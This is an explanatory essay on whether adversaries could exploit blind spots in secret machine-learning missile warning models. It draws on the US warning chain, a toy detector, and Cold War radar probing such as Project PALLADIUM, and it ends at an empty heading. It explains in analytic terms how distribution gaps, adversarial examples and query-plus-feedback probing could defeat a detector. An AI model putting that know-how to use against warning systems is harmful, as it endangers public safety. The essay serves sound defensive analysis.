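# Could adversaries find and exploit the blind spots of secret missile warning models?

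## What is a warning model, and why would it have blind spots?

A missile warning system detects missile launches, works out where the missiles are heading, and passes that assessment to people who may have to respond within minutes. A warning model is a machine-learning model that helps the system detect or classify launches or incoming objects from sensor data. It learns from examples instead of following rules written by hand, so its behavior depends heavily on which examples it was trained on. A blind spot is a set of inputs that the model misses or misclassifies, often because its training data contained few similar examples.

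Governments keep the models and the data secret, and no public source documents an attack on the blind spots of a deployed nuclear warning model. Concern about such an attack is based on laboratory work with other models and on inference from public information about warning systems.

### From satellite to president

The public record is mostly American, so outsiders can describe only the American warning chain in some detail. It starts with satellites. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) explains that short-wave infrared sensors detect the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight. The Defense Support Program satellites did this work for half a century. The US Space Force retired the last two in September 2026, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon,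 2026), which leaves the newer Space-Based Infrared System to do it while the next generation arrives.

Ground radars detect a missile after satellites do. They bounce radio waves off it, so they can track it after its engines stop, but they can't detect it until it climbs above their horizon. In the NZ Herald, the nuclear security researcher Bruce Blair estimated that satellites would detect the plume of a North Korean missile within one minute and that two radar sites in Alaska would detect the missile within a few minutes. A missile launched from deep inside Russia would take longer to come into a radar's view. Specialists use the term "dual phenomenology" for confirmation by two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics.

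Then people assess what the sensors show. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes how this worked in 1985 at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. When another country launched a missile, the command director routinely contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon opened a conference call, and quickly told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. The organisation has changed since. In written questions to a nominee in October 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee said that Space Command runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data, while Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of warning and attack assessment as a whole. All of this is part of a nuclear command network of perhaps 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

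A long-range missile from Russian territory would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine close to the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on the command of nuclear forces. Analysts cited there give the president less than 10 minutes to decide. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) puts the launch sequence for a counterstrike at five minutes or more. That leaves about 15 of the 30 minutes for detection, radar confirmation, human assessment and getting the president on the line. The submarine missile leaves no time for these steps, so some part of the sequence has to be shortened. This time pressure is a clear reason for the military to want software that sorts sensor data faster.

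### What machine learning does there now

The clearest official account of a warning model is Sodders (2023), *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, which describes a fairly modest tool called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. It was a $5.4 million project at Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm. A track is a series of sensor readings that software has attributed to one moving object. Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or five or six real events a month. The model uses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to sort real tracks from false ones. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it could have cut the false ones by 80 percent without discarding any real ones.

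The reliability of that last figure depends on how many real tracks were in the trial, and Sodders did not give that number. If real tracks were as rare there as in daily operation, there were only about 83, and a filter that wrongly throws out one real missile in 28 would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes on all 83. The team may well have added real tracks, which would make the evidence stronger, but it would still cover only the kinds of missile that somebody had already launched.

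It is also unclear what the filter does with a track it rejects. Sodders described a tool that reduces the number of false events operators see. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told C4ISRNET that it would mark a doubtful track but still show it to the operator, who would decide. The difference matters because an operator can overrule a wrong label but can't notice a mistake if the filter has removed the track.

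The Space Force planned to accept the tool for operations in early 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described software that Northrop had been developing in 2024 and that would help "if successful". It describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. Space Systems Command has meanwhile accepted FORGE, new ground software for the infrared satellites. Its announcement didn't mention machine learning, but that omission proves little either way.

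The other uses of AI are still proposals. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for AI that would fuse radar, satellite and intelligence data into alerts with confidence scores. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the alerts might go to an analyst or feed an automated workflow. Bids were due on 24 September, so the system is not yet in service. Agahi mentions another idea: comparing the signature of a suspected launch (the pattern an object produces in a sensor, here the heat of its plume) with the signatures of known missiles. An unknown missile would have no stored signature to compare against.

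Isabelle Williams wrote more broadly in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise while governments have only a limited understanding of the risks. Her examples include intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, so they don't show how much the warning sensors themselves rely on machine learning.

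### Why nobody can train on a real attack

No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so no sensor has recorded the kind of attack a warning model is meant to recognise. Developers instead have a mix of satellite data from other launches. It covers decades of test flights and space launches, as well as shorter-range missiles fired in wars, including the Iraqi launches that the Defense Support Program detected in 1991.

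Falcone and colleagues argue that even these launches are too infrequent to train on, and that developers will supplement them with simulated ones. If the intelligence about a missile is wrong, its simulated launches will be wrong too. The model will learn the error, and there may be too few real launches for anyone to notice. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, also argues that launch data is scarce. He adds that even with enough data, a model with good measured accuracy would still make some mistakes, because its decisions are statistical.

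The one well-documented project is a partial exception. Its developers drew on operational logs, and Northrop described the training data as real-world data. This was possible because the tool mainly recognises false tracks, and the logs supply thousands of those every month. But the logs can't supply examples of a missile that has never flown in view of a satellite. Stengel said that when a country introduces a new weapon, developers have to add it to the "training scenarios". He did not explain where the examples come from in such cases, but simulation and intelligence estimates seem to be the only likely sources.

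Tests are also an imperfect guide to how a model will perform in war. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an adversary may never rehearse its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so nobody can be confident in an algorithm based only on peacetime behaviour. They add that the run-up to a nuclear war would leave no time to learn. They were writing about algorithms that track mobile missile launchers on the ground. Their reasoning also applies to missile warning, though probably less strongly, because the Soviet Union could plan a launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry, whereas a large rocket is much harder to disguise while its engines are burning.

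The lack of attacks also makes a detector's track record a poor test of whether it works. A detector that never reported a nuclear missile attack would have been right every time so far. Falcone and colleagues worry that operators who watch a system correctly report "no attack" year after year will come to trust it more than they should.

### A detector with two features

An invented detector makes the problem easier to see. It measures two things about each hot spot in a satellite's view, brightness and burn time, both on a made-up scale from 0 to 10 that corresponds to no real sensor. Its training data contain missiles, fires and glints of sunlight off clouds, spread evenly over three corners of the scale:

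| | Burn time 1–4 | Burn time 6–9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Brightness 6–9** | no examples | missiles |
| **Brightness 1–4** | glints | fires |

The training distribution is the range of these examples together with their relative frequency. It has a hole where bright, brief objects would go.

A computer might derive either of two rules from these data. Rule A reports a missile whenever brightness is at least 5. Rule B reports one only when brightness and burn time are both at least 5. Both rules get every training example right, so testing them on more examples of the same kinds can't show which is better, but they disagree everywhere in the empty corner. If an adversary builds a missile with brightness 8 and burn time 2, Rule A detects it but Rule B doesn't. The rule that training produces may depend on details of the method that have nothing to do with missiles.

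Rule B can also be written as a score and a threshold. The score *s* is the smaller of the two features, and the detector reports a missile when *s* is at least the detection threshold *t*, here 5. A missed detection is a real missile with *s* below *t*, and a false alarm is anything else with *s* at or above it. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. At *t* = 7 the detector misses more than half of the familiar missiles, and at *t* = 3 the brighter fires start to cause false alarms. But the new missile scores only 2. To catch it by lowering the threshold, the operators would have to accept alarms from two-thirds of the fires and nearly half of the glints, which they would struggle to handle because they already face 1,200 false alarms for each real event.

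Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use no longer follow the distribution it was trained on. A new foreign missile is one cause, but changes made by the system's owner can also leave a warning model out of date, even if no adversary changes anything. Stengel noted that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and a change of satellites, like the one in September 2026, alters the data that any downstream model receives.

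### Unfamiliar objects and crafted inputs

The missile with burn time 2 defeats Rule B because it is unlike anything in the training data. Its designers may never have thought about the detector. Falcone and colleagues give the more realistic example of a model that was trained too narrowly on known Russian and Chinese missiles and may misclassify sensor data from a new North Korean one.

A crafted input differs from an unfamiliar one, although people often confuse the two. Take a familiar missile with brightness 6 and burn time 6, which Rule B catches. The decision boundary, the line between "missile" and "not missile", lies at 5. Someone who knows this can cut the burn time to 4.9, and Rule B will miss the missile. An input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Tamburrini describes laboratory cases in which image classifiers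 mistook school buses for ostriches and a turtle for a rifle, after alterations that a person would hardly notice. The classifier that misidentified the school buses had learned to recognise them, so unfamiliarity did not cause the error.

Tamburrini concludes by analogy that nobody can rule out the same sort of errors in nuclear early warning. But an image classifier takes in thousands of pixels, each of which an attacker can change slightly, while a track filter uses dozens of features that follow from how a heavy object flies.

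The two failures also differ in what an attacker needs to exploit them. An attacker who wants to use an empty region has to guess what the training data lacked and then build something whose signature falls there, which could take years for a missile. Even a correct guess may fail, because the empty corner does no harm if the model learned Rule A. An attacker who wants to craft an input has to know where the boundary runs, which requires the model itself, a good imitation, or a great many observed reactions. The defender could close the hole in the empty region by adding a few bright, brief examples labeled "missile", which would rule out Rule B, but no amount of data would remove the boundary, because the model has to draw one somewhere.

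### Hiding, disguise and false alarms

An attacker might want the system to miss a missile, or might settle for a warning that mislabels it as, say, a space launch. It might also want an alarm when nothing is coming. Falcone and colleagues discuss hiding and faking attacks. They expect a nuclear peer to hide missiles to cut into Washington's decision time, while a terrorist group or a weaker state might fake an attack to set two larger powers on each other. They had in mind hackers who inject false data into computers, but the motives apply equally to someone who shapes what the sensors see.

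An adversary can cause a false alarm without a blind spot in the empty corner. A decoy that burns as brightly and as long as a missile sets off both Rule A and Rule B because it resembles the missiles the detector was trained on. Gaps in training matter most when an adversary wants to hide a missile. Hiding is also the aim that fits the one warning model on public record, a filter that only removes or marks down tracks. Such a filter cannot add alarms to those the older software would raise on its own, but it can lose a real missile and make operators more inclined to believe whatever gets through.

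## What did Cold War probing of air defences reveal?

A state that wanted to find a blind spot in another country's warning system would have to test the system from outside. The best-documented attempts at anything similar date from the early Cold War, when American crews spent years working out what Soviet air defence radars could detect. Human operators, not a machine-learning model, decided which blips on the radar screens were aircraft. But an outsider faced much the same problem, because the detector was secret and its operators had good reason to hide what they had noticed.

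### What the ferrets recorded

A ferret flight goes near or into foreign airspace to record air defence signals, sometimes by provoking them. This works because a radar has to transmit, and anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal. Carroll (1964), in *The Silent War*, wrote that the specialists on board tried to capture the signal's frequency, the rate and width of its pulses, the shape and rotation of the beam, and the radar's bearing. Bearings from several points along the flight path cross at the radar's position.

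The pulse rate also limits the distance a radar can measure. A simple radar measures distance by timing an echo, and an echo that arrives after the next pulse has gone out could belong to either pulse. The longest distance it can measure without this confusion is *c*/(2*f*), where *c* is the speed of light and *f* is the number of pulses a second. At 300 pulses a second, that is 500 kilometres. The distance at which the radar would detect a particular aircraft may be much shorter. That depends partly on the receiver's sensitivity, which a listener can't work out from the signal.

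Eugene Poteat recalls in *Engineering in the CIA* (1999) that electronic intelligence got little respect when he joined the agency as an engineer around 1960. One prominent operations officer considered it worthless. Analysts could only roughly estimate a radar's performance from its signal, and most Soviet radars were too far away for their signals to be picked up at all.

The early results were patchy. Farquhar's *A Need to Know*, a history of American aerial reconnaissance, reproduces what ferrets in the Alaskan programme had recorded by July 1948 at eleven places between Wrangel Island and Manchuria. Several entries have no pulse rate, and for one cape in Kamchatka the crew noted only a "low" rate and a "wide" pulse. The Air Force's plan for 1949 told crews to keep returning to sites they already knew, because analysts needed repeated recordings to pick out details, anomalies and trends.

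### How the data shaped bomber routes

Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, wanted to locate Soviet radars so that its bombers could avoid or jam them, as The Space Review's *Robotic ravens* explains. In the summer of 1947, a converted B-29 that its crew called *Sitting Duck* flew along the Siberian coast to listen for radar signals, because the Air Force knew nothing about the radars there. Captain Robert Perry, the project officer, remembered his orders as "Go and see what radars are there."

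In nine flights, the crew found a scattered chain of early warning radars along the southern edge of the Soviet Far East and none on the Arctic coast. Farquhar writes that the Alaskan flights confirmed the choice of polar routes for the new long-range bombers. This is the clearest case of a ferret finding a gap that an attacker could use. But the crew inferred the gap from a lack of radar signals, and nine flights could not rule out a radar that was switched off.

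Flights around the border also revealed little about the interior. In February 1950 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group still knew so little about Soviet defences that it modelled the planned atomic offensive against two imagined versions of them. Farquhar reports that in the modelled night raids, bombers put 186 of 220 bombs on target against the weaker version and 176 against the stronger. On the model's assumptions, the planners' ignorance changed the result by only ten bombs.

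American engineers later found ways to pick up radar signals from further away. Poteat's colleagues wanted to locate the sites of a powerful new Soviet early warning radar that they called Tall King, so they pointed a 60-foot antenna in New Jersey at the moon and listened for signals that bounced off it. As the earth and moon turned, the sites came into view one at a time. There were a great many, and together they covered most of the country.

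Other aircraft measured how far the radars' coverage extended. A cargo plane with concealed antennas flew through the air corridors to Berlin, and a converted bomber flew around the Soviet border. Their instruments showed that Soviet radars covered low altitudes far better than analysts had estimated. Strategic Air Command quickly changed its plans so that its bombers would fly much lower. Learning that a supposed gap did not exist was probably as valuable to the bomber crews as finding a real one.

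### Project Home Run

Project Home Run, the largest of the early operations, crossed the Soviet border. From 21 March to 10 May 1956, American crews flew from Thule in Greenland to photograph the Soviet Arctic and record its radar signals. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early Overflights* (2001), the project used 16 RB-47E aircraft for photography, five RB-47H aircraft for electronic reconnaissance and 28 tankers. The crews covered 3,500 miles of coast, from the Kola Peninsula near Finland to the Bering Strait.

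The magazine reports 156 missions. This is consistent with *Project Home Run Operations*, in which George Brown, who planned the operations, says there were "more than 100". He was writing from memory and admitted that he no longer knew the exact number. Brown contradicts the magazine's claim that no missions were aborted. He writes that on 5 April only two tankers reached the meeting point, and every reconnaissance aircraft had to turn back. Both accounts say that the Soviets shot down none of the aircraft.

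The crews found long stretches of coast where the Soviets seemed to react little. On 14 April three aircraft photographed the closed mining city of Noril'sk. Hall reports in *The 14 April 1956 Overflight of Noril'sk, U.S.S.R.* that warning devices in the cockpits gave no sign that Soviet radars had detected the aircraft. In early May six aircraft flew roughly parallel courses across the far north-east, and Brown recalled no Soviet reaction to them either.

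The absence of fighters doesn't prove that the whole coast was a blind spot, because a radar operator may detect an aircraft that no fighter can reach. The magazine says that Moscow protested bitterly against the overflights. Part of the coast was also defended. Two years earlier, Soviet fighters had attacked an RB-47 as it approached Arkhangelsk, near the western end, and one of them put several holes in its wing just before it reached Finland. The Noril'sk flight is better evidence of a gap because the cockpit devices responded to the radars themselves, but it covers only one route on one day.

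### How many aircraft did the United States lose?

Home Run had a clean record, but the figures for reconnaissance as a whole were much worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine distinguishes overflights that the president had authorised, such as Home Run, from routine flights along the border. The routine flights were legal as long as they stayed outside Soviet airspace, but Soviet forces shot many of them down anyway.

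*High Flying Spies* (Prados, 1992) collects several differing counts of the losses. In *Peeling the onion layers*, Rogers gives another, which she added up from the memorial list in a book by the journalist William Burrows.

| Count | Period | Aircraft | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | 1950 to April 1964 | 26 shot down or forced down | 108 dead or captured |
| Prados, count to 1966 | 1950–1966 | 26 shot down or forced to land | 108 killed, others missing |
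| Prados, count to 1967 | 1950–1967 | no figure | 225 killed or missing |
| Prados, count to 1984 | 1950–1984 | at least 32 shot down, including four Taiwanese | 140 Americans killed |
| Rogers, from Burrows | Cold War | 16 lost to hostile action | 163 lost |

The matching figures of 26 and 108 probably come from a single tally whose meaning changed when it was copied. Carroll's 108 includes prisoners, while the later version treats all 108 as dead. Without the four Taiwanese aircraft, the count to 1984 is about 28, close to Carroll's 26.

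Burrows's total of 16 aircraft is low, apparently because he listed mainly large reconnaissance aircraft whose crews died. His list has about ten people per aircraft, while Carroll's has about four. The ferret that Soviet fighters shot down over the Sea of Japan in July 1953 had a crew of 18. Carroll's count may include smaller aircraft whose purpose was uncertain. He mentions a jet trainer shot down over East Germany with three officers aboard, and says that nobody had disclosed whether such trainers did electronic intelligence work. In 1992 the Russian president Boris Yeltsin gave an even lower figure of nine aircraft, but he counted only those that Soviet forces had shot down over Soviet territory during the 1950s.

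The United States appears to have lost between 16 and 28 aircraft, depending on what counts as a reconnaissance flight, and more than a hundred airmen. Prados estimates that there was more than one flight a day. At one a day, 26 losses from 1950 to early 1964 would be about one in every 200 flights, so on Prados's estimate the true rate would be lower. These were heavy losses for peacetime, and the flights also risked war, but the loss rate was low enough for them to continue year after year.

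### Soviet probes and silent radars

The Soviet Union also sent aircraft to listen in on air defences. Carroll wrote in 1964 that Soviet aircraft regularly patrolled the waters off Alaska, that two had once flown over part of the state, and that Soviet aircraft had intruded into West Germany at least 90 times in two years. Soviet bombers flew over the US Pacific Fleet several times, and Soviet trawlers off the American coasts carried more electronics than they needed for fishing. In later years, bombers approached Britain so often that the Royal Air Force kept fighters on standby to meet them. Much less is public about what Soviet analysts learned from this.

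Soviet crews may well have learned more per flight than American crews did. American forces, according to Carroll, usually operated with every transmitter on, so a Soviet aircraft could collect plenty of signals from 100 miles offshore. Soviet operators kept their equipment off until the last minute, so an American crew might have to cross the border to record the radars that tracked aircraft and guided missiles. The Space Review describes crews who flew straight at the border and turned away just before reaching it, or flew alongside other aircraft to make an attack look imminent. Satellites were safer but easier to evade, since Soviet operators knew when one would pass overhead and could switch off until it had gone.

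In 1964 an official at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, outlined a way around this. The plan, which never got beyond a proposal, was for a very fast spy plane to cross the Soviet Union diagonally and provoke the radars into transmitting while three satellites recorded their signals.

Two American maps from June 1949, which Farquhar reproduces, show the effect of Soviet restraint most clearly. In western Europe, ferret aircraft picked up only 15 radar stations in the first half of 1949, while another 140 that they had heard during 1947 and 1948 had not been heard since. In the Far East, crews could still hear 17 stations, but 39 had gone silent.

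American officials disagreed about the reason. Major General Francis Ankenbrandt, the Air Force's director of communications, thought the Soviets were detecting approaching ferrets by the aircraft's navigation radar and switching off their own sets. Intelligence analysts thought the Soviets were replacing old foreign sets with their own, perhaps because they had run out of spare parts, had moved the better foreign sets inland or had trouble training people to use them. Listening alone couldn't show which explanation was right. The difference mattered to bomber pilots because missing sets would leave a gap in the coverage, whereas a gap left by sets that were only switched off would close as soon as a war began.

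### PALLADIUM

The CIA needed a better answer because of Oxcart, the aircraft it was developing to replace the U-2 spy plane. Oxcart would fly at about 90,000 feet and more than three times the speed of sound, and its designers had shaped it to reflect as little radar energy as possible. Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, writes that President Eisenhower would not let Oxcart fly over the Soviet Union unless the agency could prove that Soviet radars would not detect it. The CIA knew how powerful the radars were and how far they reached, but not how faint an echo they could pick up or how good their operators were.

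Poteat's 2014 memoir describes a smaller trial with the same logic, meant to find out whether Tall King could measure altitude. An RB-47 over the Sea of Japan changed only its altitude, suddenly dropping 5,000 feet and climbing back. A nearby National Security Agency (NSA) listening post heard the Soviets report the change, which gave the Americans a clear answer.

Project PALLADIUM extended this to the aircraft's apparent size. Poteat's team sent false echoes into a Soviet radar so that its operators saw an aircraft that did not exist. The team could choose the false aircraft's speed, altitude and path, as well as its radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar energy. The cross-section could range from that of an almost undetectable aircraft to that of a very conspicuous one.

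The Soviet response was harder to observe, because nobody could look at the operators' screens. Poteat's team considered various Soviet reactions before it found communication links on which the operators reported what they were tracking. An NSA team listened to those links as each ghost flew and learned in real time whether the operators had seen it.

The smallest ghost that the operators reported indicated their detection threshold. If, on an invented scale, they reported ghosts of size 8, 4 and 2 but not one of size 1, the smallest size they could detect would lie somewhere between 1 and 2. A single miss could also mean that an operator had looked away, so an experimenter would want to repeat the trial near the threshold. Even repeated trials would measure the radar and its crew together, but that was no drawback for Oxcart, which would have to get past both.

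This method resembles the way researchers attack machine-learning models. Each ghost was a query, one input given to a detector whose response the attacker can observe. The intercepted reports were a feedback channel, which is any observable reaction that lets an attacker judge whether and how it was detected.

The most elaborate trial took place near Havana during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Poteat's team wanted to measure the radar of the SA-2, the Soviet anti-aircraft missile, but the operators would switch the radar on only if they expected to fire. To give them a reason, a destroyer off the coast created a ghost that looked like an American fighter about to fly over Cuba. A submarine in Havana Bay was then to surface and release metal spheres of different sizes, which balloons would carry into the ghost's path for the radar to detect. Spheres reflect radar equally from every side,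 so the Americans knew how strong an echo each one should return. The smallest sphere the operators reported would correspond to the smallest aircraft the SA-2 radar could track.

Cuban fighters took off to intercept the ghost, and the team kept it just ahead of them. When a Cuban pilot radioed that he had the intruder in sight and was about to fire, the Americans switched it off. Poteat tells this as a funny story, but it also shows a weakness in the method, because the pilot had reported seeing an aircraft that wasn't there. Intercepted reports record what people say they detected, and people under pressure can persuade themselves that they have seen what they expect.

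Poteat writes that the team found Soviet radars would detect and track Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon, which by then surprised none of them. More usefully, the work gave the next generation of designers a target by showing how small a cross-section an aircraft would need to pass through Soviet radar coverage undetected. He says the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft eventually met that target.

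A target figure for radar cross-section was valuable to designers because each reduction added cost and hurt performance, and without a figure they couldn't know when to stop. For a given radar, detection range grows with the fourth root of the cross-section, so halving the range means cutting the cross-section to one sixteenth.

All of this rests mainly on Poteat's memory. His 1999 and 2014 accounts agree closely, but he wrote both decades after the events, and neither gives the measured thresholds or the number of trials. Goldberg (1968), in *Quality Elint*, an article in the CIA's own journal, reports that the agency expanded its precision measurements of radars in 1962 and 1963 to judge how vulnerable its reconnaissance vehicles were. This supports part of the background and makes Poteat's account more plausible, but it does not confirm what happened off Havana.

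### Why some probes worked and others failed

The clearest difference between PALLADIUM and an ordinary ferret flight was control over the input. The crew of *Sitting Duck* could choose a route, but they depended on whatever the Soviets transmitted and couldn't find out whether a smaller aircraft would have got through. Poteat's team could change the size of the ghost while keeping everything else the same.

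Probes were also much easier to repeat with ghosts, because no crew could be killed. The border flights were still repeated many times. The RB-47H crews of a single wing flew thousands of missions in about a decade, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing RB-47H Stratojet*.

A probe is of little use if nobody can interpret the signals it collects. In 1939 the Luftwaffe sent the airship *Graf Zeppelin* along Britain's east coast with radio receivers to find out whether the tall masts there belonged to a radar system. The masts did, but the Germans failed to identify the system. One explanation is that the British stations used wavelengths several times longer than German radars did, so their signals did not match what the listeners expected. Another is that the receivers on board were not working properly. Either way, the Germans had no second source, such as intercepted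 tracking reports, that could have corrected them.

A defender can also distort the response deliberately. One example is in a CIA assessment of the first eight U-2 flights over the Soviet bloc, in June and July 1956, which is available from The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents. On 5 July, a U-2 disappeared from Soviet tracking reports as it entered Soviet territory. A track reappeared later, but only Moscow reported it, and at almost exactly half the true altitude. The CIA's analysts suspected that the Soviets had dropped the track on purpose, to avoid telling their whole network that an intruder was approaching Moscow and that nobody could stop it. If they were right, anyone who believed the reports would have marked a blind spot over the western Soviet Union that didn't exist.

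The same flights showed another limit to probing, which is that a defence can learn from it. Soviet tracking had improved noticeably by 9 July. The next day the Soviets followed a U-2 for 3,000 miles with only two short lapses, and one of their altitude reports was just 100 feet off. The analysts believed that the flights had also hastened the arrival of a new height-finding radar. The operators improved within days, though most of the radars stayed the same. PALLADIUM's results lasted longer because they depended largely on the sensitivity of the equipment, and the Soviets could not quickly replace so many radars.

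The successful probes had four advantages: the Americans could repeat the trial, control the input, read the response and count on the defence to change slowly. None of these necessarily applies to missile warning. An infrared satellite emits no radar pulses for an adversary to record, so the adversary would have to learn from the defender's reaction alone. It would usually have to launch a real missile, which costs far more than a false radar target and is harder to adjust. The defender could also retrain a warning model much faster than the Soviet Union could replace a network of radars, if it noticed the probing and had examples to retrain on.

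## What can an adversary see when a warning system reacts?

An adversary that launches a test missile knows what it launched and when, but not what the other side's sensors recorded. It has to infer that from whatever it can observe afterwards. Five feedback channels might help, but each has a weakness as evidence about a sensor or a warning model.

| Feedback channel | What an outsider might learn | What else could explain it |
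|---|---|---|
| Radar transmissions | Whether a radar is on, and sometimes where it points | A tip-off or a routine schedule |
| Operators' communications | What the operators think they are tracking | Human error or deliberate deception |
| Aircraft and alert movements | That somebody took a warning seriously | A computer fault, a drill or other intelligence |
| Public alerts | Where and when a government expects an impact | A policy of warning early, or a broken link in the chain |
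| Official statements | How officials explain what happened | Politics, secrecy or an honest mistake |

Intercepting operator reports worked well for PALLADIUM, but armed forces now generally encrypt the links that carry them. The recent public cases all come from the last three channels. No public evidence links any of these cases to a warning model. They are still useful because a model's output would have to pass through the same people and procedures before an outsider saw any effect.

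### What a radar gives away and a satellite doesn't

Poteat gives no date, but apparently in the mid-1960s he and his colleagues turned to Hen House, a huge Soviet radar that American satellites had photographed deep inside the country. The lower atmosphere scatters some of the energy from such a powerful transmitter back to the ground well beyond the horizon, so the team put two antennas and an unattended receiver on an island in the Baltic. The receiver picked up the first Hen House transmission and every later one.

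The signal's exact frequency depended on where the radar was pointing. The Americans could measure it to work out the direction of the beam and match that to likely targets, and they found that Hen House tracked aircraft as often as satellites. They also noticed that Hen House switched off when the launch of an American reconnaissance satellite from California was long delayed, and came back on the instant the satellite lifted off.

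When the radar switched on, the satellite was thousands of miles beyond the radar's horizon, so Hen House can't have detected it. Somebody must have told the operators about the launch. Poteat credits a Soviet spy network, although a ship listening to the launch site's radio traffic might also have alerted them. An analyst who took the switch-on as evidence that the radar had detected the satellite would have badly overestimated the radar's capability. Poteat's memoir appears to be the only public source for the episode.

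An adversary can also pick up a radar's signals after they bounce off the object it is tracking. From a site in northern Iran, the CIA's Melody project picked up Soviet radar signals reflected from Soviet test missiles in flight. Poteat writes that Melody caught the Soviets testing an anti-aircraft missile against ballistic missiles, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 forbade. When Henry Kissinger read out the dates and times of the tests to his Soviet counterpart, the Soviets stopped the tests and began hunting for a spy, although the leak had come from their own radar signals.

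An adversary can learn much less from an infrared satellite. The satellite detects a rocket by collecting the heat it gives off, so detection sends no signal to the missile or a listener nearby. The satellite radios data to the ground, but presumably in encrypted form and whether or not anything is burning below. An outsider who knows the satellite's orbit can estimate what it can see, but can't tell whether it registered a particular plume or how the software on the ground classified it. Any visible sign comes only after people have made a decision.

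### Aircraft that took off with no missile in the air

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. American diplomats used the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a cable to its mission at NATO, to tell allies that every command had identified the data as false in less than six minutes.

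Anyone watching the airfields would have seen a strong reaction to an attack that no sensor had reported. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the fault was in the computers behind them. An observer would therefore have learned nothing from the take-offs about what American sensors could detect.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, soon complained to President Carter. The ambassador delivered the message on 13 November, according to a report to Carter held by the National Security Archive (1979), although other official records give the 14th. American newspapers had carried the story on the 11th, so we can't tell from the timing whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alert on its own.

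The wording of Brezhnev's message gives a better clue. He wrote that "reports" described an alert that neither Carter nor any responsible official had been told about. Sources had misled The New York Times into printing much the same thing. In fact, an aide, Odom, had phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, in the middle of the night. Brezhnev repeated the newspaper's mistake, which suggests that he, or whoever drafted the message, relied on the press. This is not proof, because a government with a secret source has good reason to cite a newspaper instead. Odom also doubted that the message was sincere, and in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert* he dismissed it as the start of a propaganda campaign.

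In June 1980 the warning system produced false reports of 2 and then 200 submarine missiles, which the Pentagon blamed on a faulty computer chip. Bomber crews started their engines, but unlike in the earlier false alarm, no fighters took off. The president's command post taxied into position and stayed on the ground. A separate command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already judged the warning false, and stayed up for several hours. The two false alarms were similar, but the visible reactions differed, largely because people had changed how they responded. An observer who assumed that the movements directly reflected the warning system's output would have concluded that the system itself had changed.

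Some reactions are almost invisible to an adversary. On 3 October 1979, five weeks before the November alarm, a warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon's command centre phoned Odom at four in the morning. Odom later told Brzezinski he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A Soviet observer would have had little chance of noticing the call.

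### The West Coast flight stop

North Korea launched a missile at 7:27 a.m. local time on 11 January 2022, which was 2:27 p.m. on 10 January in California. Starting at around 2:30 p.m., American air traffic controllers kept some West Coast flights on the ground and diverted others for about 15 minutes, and couldn't explain to the pilots why.

CNN's Lillis, Starr and Liebermann reported in *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US* that the first readings had suggested a threat as far away as the Aleutian Islands or the Californian coast. NORAD discarded those readings within minutes, and the missile fell into the sea between China and Japan. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, told CNN that early estimates often go wrong because the missile's engine is still firing. A sensor at an awkward angle can show that a missile is climbing without showing where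 it is going.

Pyongyang could have learned from the flight stop that somebody in the United States knew about the launch within minutes and was briefly worried. It would already have assumed that the United States knew, since NORAD and Strategic Command track every missile launch in the world, as ABC30's *US grounded some planes on West Coast as 'precaution'* noted. Anonymous sources told journalists the more interesting detail, that the early estimate of the missile's trajectory was wrong.

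It isn't clear that the warning system directly caused the flight stop. NORAD insisted that it had issued no warning and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, had made the decision. The War Zone's *Incoming North Korean Missile Warning Prompted FAA's Mysterious Air Traffic Halt* cites pilots and radio traffic that mentioned a national security issue, and describes the FAA's statement, issued 20 hours later, as ambiguous. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that during routine coordination people had made some early decisions that "probably didn't need to get made". If he was right, the flight stop was evidence of how people reacted on a conference call rather than of how the warning system worked.

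### Sirens in Japan and Ukraine

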